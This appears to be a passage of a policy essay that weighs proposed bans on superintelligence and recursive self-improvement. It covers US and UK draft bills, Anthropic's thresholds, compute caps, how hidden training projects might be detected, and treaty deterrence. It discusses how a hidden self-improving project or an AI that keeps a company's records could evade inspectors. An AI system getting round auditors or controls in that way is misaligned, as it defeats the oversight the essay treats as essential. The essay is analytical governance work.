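No country has yet banned superintelligence. American bills that have not passed by the end of the current Congress in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

The bills differ in how much of the argument they would put into law. Khanna's comes closest to P4, because it targets self-improvement and would let developers build other advanced systems under licence. The bill from Sanders and Casar would enact nearly all of the conclusion. Despite its title, it defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. AGI would meet that definition even if it were never allowed to improve itself, and some people might say that today's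 general models already do.

ControlAI's draft would probably rule out restricted AGI too, though less directly. It defines superintelligence by a system's power to overcome the armed forces, the police and the government, not by its intelligence. But it also forbids work designed to improve four "precursor" skills, including the ability to obtain money independently and use it to acquire staff or infrastructure. An AGI that could run a small business would have that skill. Someone who accepts P4 and rejects P5 therefore has reason to read such bills closely before supporting them.

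### Company thresholds

Some developers have written their own limits. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. It thinks a credible pause would require well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic argues that one company stopping alone would mostly change who was in the lead.

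The Future of Life Institute reports in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026 and abandoned its promises to pause unsafe development by itself. The institute campaigns against Anthropic's work on self-improvement, so its account is hostile, but dropping these promises is consistent with Anthropic's view that unilateral pauses achieve little. Without them, Anthropic's remaining offer depends on a verification system that nobody has built.

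The policy still contains a threshold for what Anthropic calls dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By the autumn, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically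 accelerated progress.

Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a company near a threshold of 2 can honestly report being on either side of it. Mowshowitz expects developers to use this freedom. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that a laboratory whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result, and that a laboratory will act on an obvious danger its rules missed. He would still like companies to honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because otherwise it commits them to nothing.

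A statute would at least stop the company from changing the limit on its own. Legislators would still have to define the limit by something that outsiders could observe. A multiplier on research speed is a poor choice because it depends on guessing how fast the research would have gone without AI. A rule about who makes which decisions would be easier to check.

### Three test cases

The wording of a limit matters because AI companies do not share one definition of recursive self-improvement, as Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Fortune that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. A ban on any use of AI to improve AI would therefore outlaw ordinary practice. If the ban covered only fully autonomous self-improvement, it might not apply until that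 had already happened.

#### A laboratory whose AI writes 80% of its code

In the first case, AI writes four-fifths of a laboratory's code, but this isn't recursive self-improvement in the strict sense because people still decide what to build. A cap on computing power would not stop it as long as each training run stayed below the limit.

Under ControlAI's draft, whether an AI acts with "material autonomy" depends on who made the decisions, regardless of how much code the AI wrote. An AI acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. Suppose an engineer asks an AI to reduce a model's memory use by a fifth. If she reads and approves its plan before it writes all the code, the laboratory is within the law. If she looks only at the finished result, the AI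 has chosen the method without approval, and the laboratory may be committing an offence.

This distinction seems right, but it would affect current practice. Anthropic's engineers can already let Claude choose the method, and by September Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, still under human supervision. How much of that work would be legal depends on how often someone approved the next step in advance.

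Under the draft's definition of material autonomy, a company could comply by paying an engineer to click "approve" on plans that nobody reads. When ControlAI defines dangerous skills elsewhere in the draft, it disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The definition of material autonomy lacks those words and would be much stronger with them.

#### A narrow program that speeds up training

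Suppose a program's only ability is finding faster ways to train neural networks, and it never alters itself. Going by the published summary, Khanna's ban would not cover it, because the program improves other models. The strict definition of recursive self-improvement would not cover it either.

ControlAI's draft might restrict some narrow tools used to develop AI. Its definition of automated research includes optimising AI systems or their components and designising specialised hardware for them. It counts any system that adapts in ways its developers did not fully specify as AI. This excludes a compiler that follows fixed rules, but the draft could cover AlphaChip, which learned to lay out computer chips, when it works on chips meant for AI. The research must be automated "to a substantial extent", so a court might allow a single narrow program.

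Licensing AI systems one at a time would be sensible for a single program but not for fifty that work together. Drexler's route to an intelligence explosion consists entirely of narrow systems, each of which looks harmless alone, so a regulator could approve every part of a closed loop of self-improvement. It would be better to examine the laboratory as a whole and ask how much of the path from an idea to a tested model runs without a human decision.

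#### A small firm whose downloaded model retrains itself

In the last case, a firm of twelve people downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and uses it to answer customers. Each night the model picks out the day's most successful conversations and retrains itself on them. Nobody checks the result unless customers complain.

This is literal self-improvement, with no person involved. Khanna's ban and ControlAI's draft both appear to cover it, and the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid a system that could modify its own functions. Under ControlAI's draft, a guilty company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and an individual could go to prison for life. A court would have to consider any steps the firm had taken to limit the risk, but the maximum penalty is still far too harsh when the model is only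 getting slowly better at handling refunds.

A cap on computing power would rightly allow the nightly retraining, which uses a tiny fraction of 10^27 operations. But a cap alone would also let the laboratory fully automate its research, as long as each run was small enough. A workable rule probably needs to consider both computing power and human oversight. It could forbid a project from letting AI make material research decisions that no informed person has approved, if the project uses more than a set amount of computing power in total, including experiments. The laboratory would then have to keep people reading the plans, and the narrow program would count as part of the laboratory's work. The small firm would be exempt, which would be safe only while small projects stayed weak.

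### Finding a hidden project

Inspectors could detect large training runs much more easily than small ones. Training a model with 10^27 operations in 100 days takes roughly 290,000 H100 chips, if they work at 40% of full speed, and with cooling they would draw around 400 megawatts. Newer chips would reduce these numbers, but a government would still have great difficulty hiding the power lines. A run of 10^24 operations would need about 290 chips in the same time, and those would fit in a large room.

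Anthropic nevertheless considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. A data center may be visible, but the same chips can serve chatbot customers and train a forbidden model on the same day. Automated research is even harder to detect from outside because it doesn't require one enormous run. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computing power on experiments, so a cap that applied only to single runs would leave most research unrestricted.

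ControlAI's draft would rely partly on rules like those banks follow to prevent money laundering. Companies that supply computing power would have to record each customer, the amount supplied and its stated purpose, and report any use they suspected was connected with an offence. A developer could avoid such reports by using its own data centres, so Khanna's bill would also put independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, reporting directly to the new agency. According to Brakel, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI themselves proposed on-site inspectors in September. Brakel also wants governments to invest in verification technology built into chips.

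METR's work inside Anthropic suggests that auditors can learn a lot when a company cooperates, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing everything it learned. Statutory auditors could give the confidential evidence to an agency with the power to halt development. Their job would be much harder at a company that wanted to mislead them, and harder still if the company's AI kept the records.

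### How better algorithms erode a cap

Suppose Aguirre's cap keeps developers just short of a dangerous system today. If better algorithms cut the computing power that system needs by two-thirds each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues used, the regulator must also lower the cap by two-thirds each year to keep the system out of reach.

| Years from now | Cap needed | H100 chips for a 100-day run | Power |
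|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 400 | 0.6 MW |

A forbidden run would at first need as much electricity as a city, but after six years it would need only as much as a medium-sized office building. By then the cap would also apply to many universities and ordinary companies, so the regulator would have far more people to watch and much smaller runs to find. Aguirre proposed his cap in March 2025, and at this rate 10^27 operations can already do what would have taken about seven times as many then.

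The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, as one higher estimate suggests, the run would need only a single chip after six years. At a factor of 1.5 a year, which is closer to the gains researchers have found for small models, it would still need about 25,000 chips. The lower rate might be more realistic under a cap, because some of the best methods help mainly at large scale, where developers could no longer test them.

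A ban on automated AI research would also slow the erosion of the cap, since fewer researchers would be looking for better algorithms. The cap would in turn limit what a secret research project could do, so the two limits work better together. MIRI's draft follows this reasoning and also restricts some human research. Its initial cap of 10^24 operations, close to the bottom row of the table, leaves less room for surprises but requires intrusive inspection from the first day.

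### Countries that stay out

A treaty has to deter states that sign and then cheat. Let G be what a state expects to gain by secretly getting ahead, S what it loses if the others catch it, and q the chance that they do. Cheating pays when

(1 − q)G > qS.

If the gain from cheating is ten times the penalty, inspectors must catch more than 91% of violations to deter cheating. No one has shown that inspectors could do that for AI. Anthropic points out that governments have verified agreements on other complex technologies, such as the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but that the methods and trust took decades to build.

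The calculation assumes that winning is worth something. A government that accepted P1 would expect to lose control of its own superintelligence, just as a rival would, so G would be small or negative and the government would have little reason to cheat. The treaty would then mostly need to reassure each side that the other also accepted P1. A state that thinks it can control a superintelligence expects to gain from building one, so it will be tempted to cheat however good the inspectors are. Persuading officials that P1 is true could therefore help a treaty as much as better detection would.

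President Trump does not appear to accept P1. Roll Call reports that at the UN in September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Under both the Sanders–Casar and Khanna bills, the government would have to seek international agreements, but neither bill could make a president want one. Casar said that some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

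Chip controls might be enough to limit smaller countries. A state that cannot buy or make several hundred thousand advanced chips cannot exceed Aguirre's cap, whether or not it has signed an agreement. However, the number of chips needed to exceed the cap will fall each year.

Deterrence through the threat of sabotage could apply even to a large state that refuses to join, because it requires no agreement. However, a state would have to know when a rival was getting dangerously close, and automated research inside an existing data centre looks much the same from outside as other work there. A government might attack because of a false alarm, or wait too long. Debs and Monteiro's finding that transparency keeps the peace applies here too, because inspections would leave rivals with less to guess about. Sabotage therefore makes more sense as a penalty for breaking an inspected agreement than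 as a replacement for one.

### Open-weight models

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the best open-weight model, which came from China, was about three months behind the best closed models that the public could use. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

A short gap between closed models and their open-weight equivalents leaves regulators little time to respond. If a company released a closed model that could do AI research unaided, and regulators took six months to recognise the danger and write a rule, someone might have published an open-weight equivalent by then. Nobody can recall a published model, because anyone may have a copy. Users can also train away its restrictions cheaply, as Esvelt found. A law would have to prevent the release itself, in every country where a developer might publish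 such a model.

Anthropic's conditional offer to pause would require Chinese laboratories to stop too, because a developer three months behind is surely near the frontier. Some of those laboratories gain customers by publishing their models.

Someone with a laptop might have an open-weight model capable of designing its successor, but they would still need a data centre to build it. A limit on computing power would therefore keep some of its value after dangerous models had spread, as long as training still required a lot of it. A freeze might also widen the gap between open models and the leading ones if the developers of open models are partly copying the leaders' methods and outputs. If they are doing their own research, a freeze that left them out would let them overtake the leaders.

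### The costs of enforcement

A limit that is harder to evade has to cover more of ordinary life. Inspecting a few dozen very large data centres is no more intrusive than inspecting nuclear plants. Registering every cluster above 16 H100s would cover university departments and small companies, and enforcing the year-six cap might require the authorities to know what was running on machines in thousands of buildings. Restrictions on research would also interfere with publication and conversation. A government could use the records collected for enforcement to watch journalists or political opponents.

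ControlAI's draft partly protects against this. Officials could use the information from suppliers only under the act. Ministers who wanted to impose precautions on developers would have to give Parliament their evidence that the precautions were adequate and went no further than necessary. They would also have to review that assessment at least every six months. These are good provisions, though a later government could repeal them and keep the registers.

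An agency that decides who may train advanced models would also be very powerful. Large companies can afford licences, lawyers and resident auditors more easily than new competitors can, and they would have good reason to seek the agency's favour. The agency might permit work for its own country's military that it forbade to everyone else, and a secret government project would be the worst place for an uninspected self-improving system. Aguirre answers that unrestricted AGI would concentrate power far more. He is probably right, but that is a reason for the rules to bind the state too. ControlAI's draft applies its prohibitions to the Crown, and any similar law should also cover the government.

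Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict output together. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

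Their caution is understandable, since a group of companies could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high and competitors out. The problem mostly disappears if a legislature sets the limit, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Antitrust law is therefore more a reason to prefer legislation to private agreements than an objection to limits.

These drawbacks seem acceptable for a cap that applies only to the largest data centres, given the stakes P1 and P3 suggest. They become much harder to justify as the cap falls to cover smaller ones. Unless algorithms stop improving, such a cap is better seen as a delay of perhaps five or ten years than as a permanent solution.

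### If prevention is likely to fail

Some people who accept the dangers, including mkualquiera, doubt that any limit will hold and would put preparation first. A ban would fail if even one secret project succeeded in any year. The case for preparation has become stronger in some ways, because algorithms keep improving, the best open models are close behind the closed ones, and the American president describes the matter as a race.

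But a limit that eventually fails can still be worth having. Suppose that without a limit there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds a superintelligence, and that an imperfect ban halves it. The ban would raise the chance of getting through the next ten years without a superintelligence from about 35% to 60%. Researchers could use the delay to work on alignment. Many of the practical measures for enforcing a ban are also useful without one. An emergency shutdown order, for example, can enforce a ban, or limit the damage if there isn't one.

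The two approaches conflict when a ban changes who builds superintelligence first. A ban that stops careful developers but not careless ones may delay superintelligence by a few years but make it more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not stopping alone. The concern is strongest for a pause by one company or country, and much weaker for a rule that binds all the leading laboratories, because a hidden project would have to overtake them with far fewer chips.

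The two groups also disagree about AGI itself. People who are sure that superintelligence is coming may want AGI soon, to study it or use it for defence, while people who think a ban could hold for twenty years have reason to wait. That choice depends on how quickly automated research is advancing and whether inspectors can detect it, and governments currently have to ask the companies for this information. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators collect some of it, so both groups have reason to support the Act.
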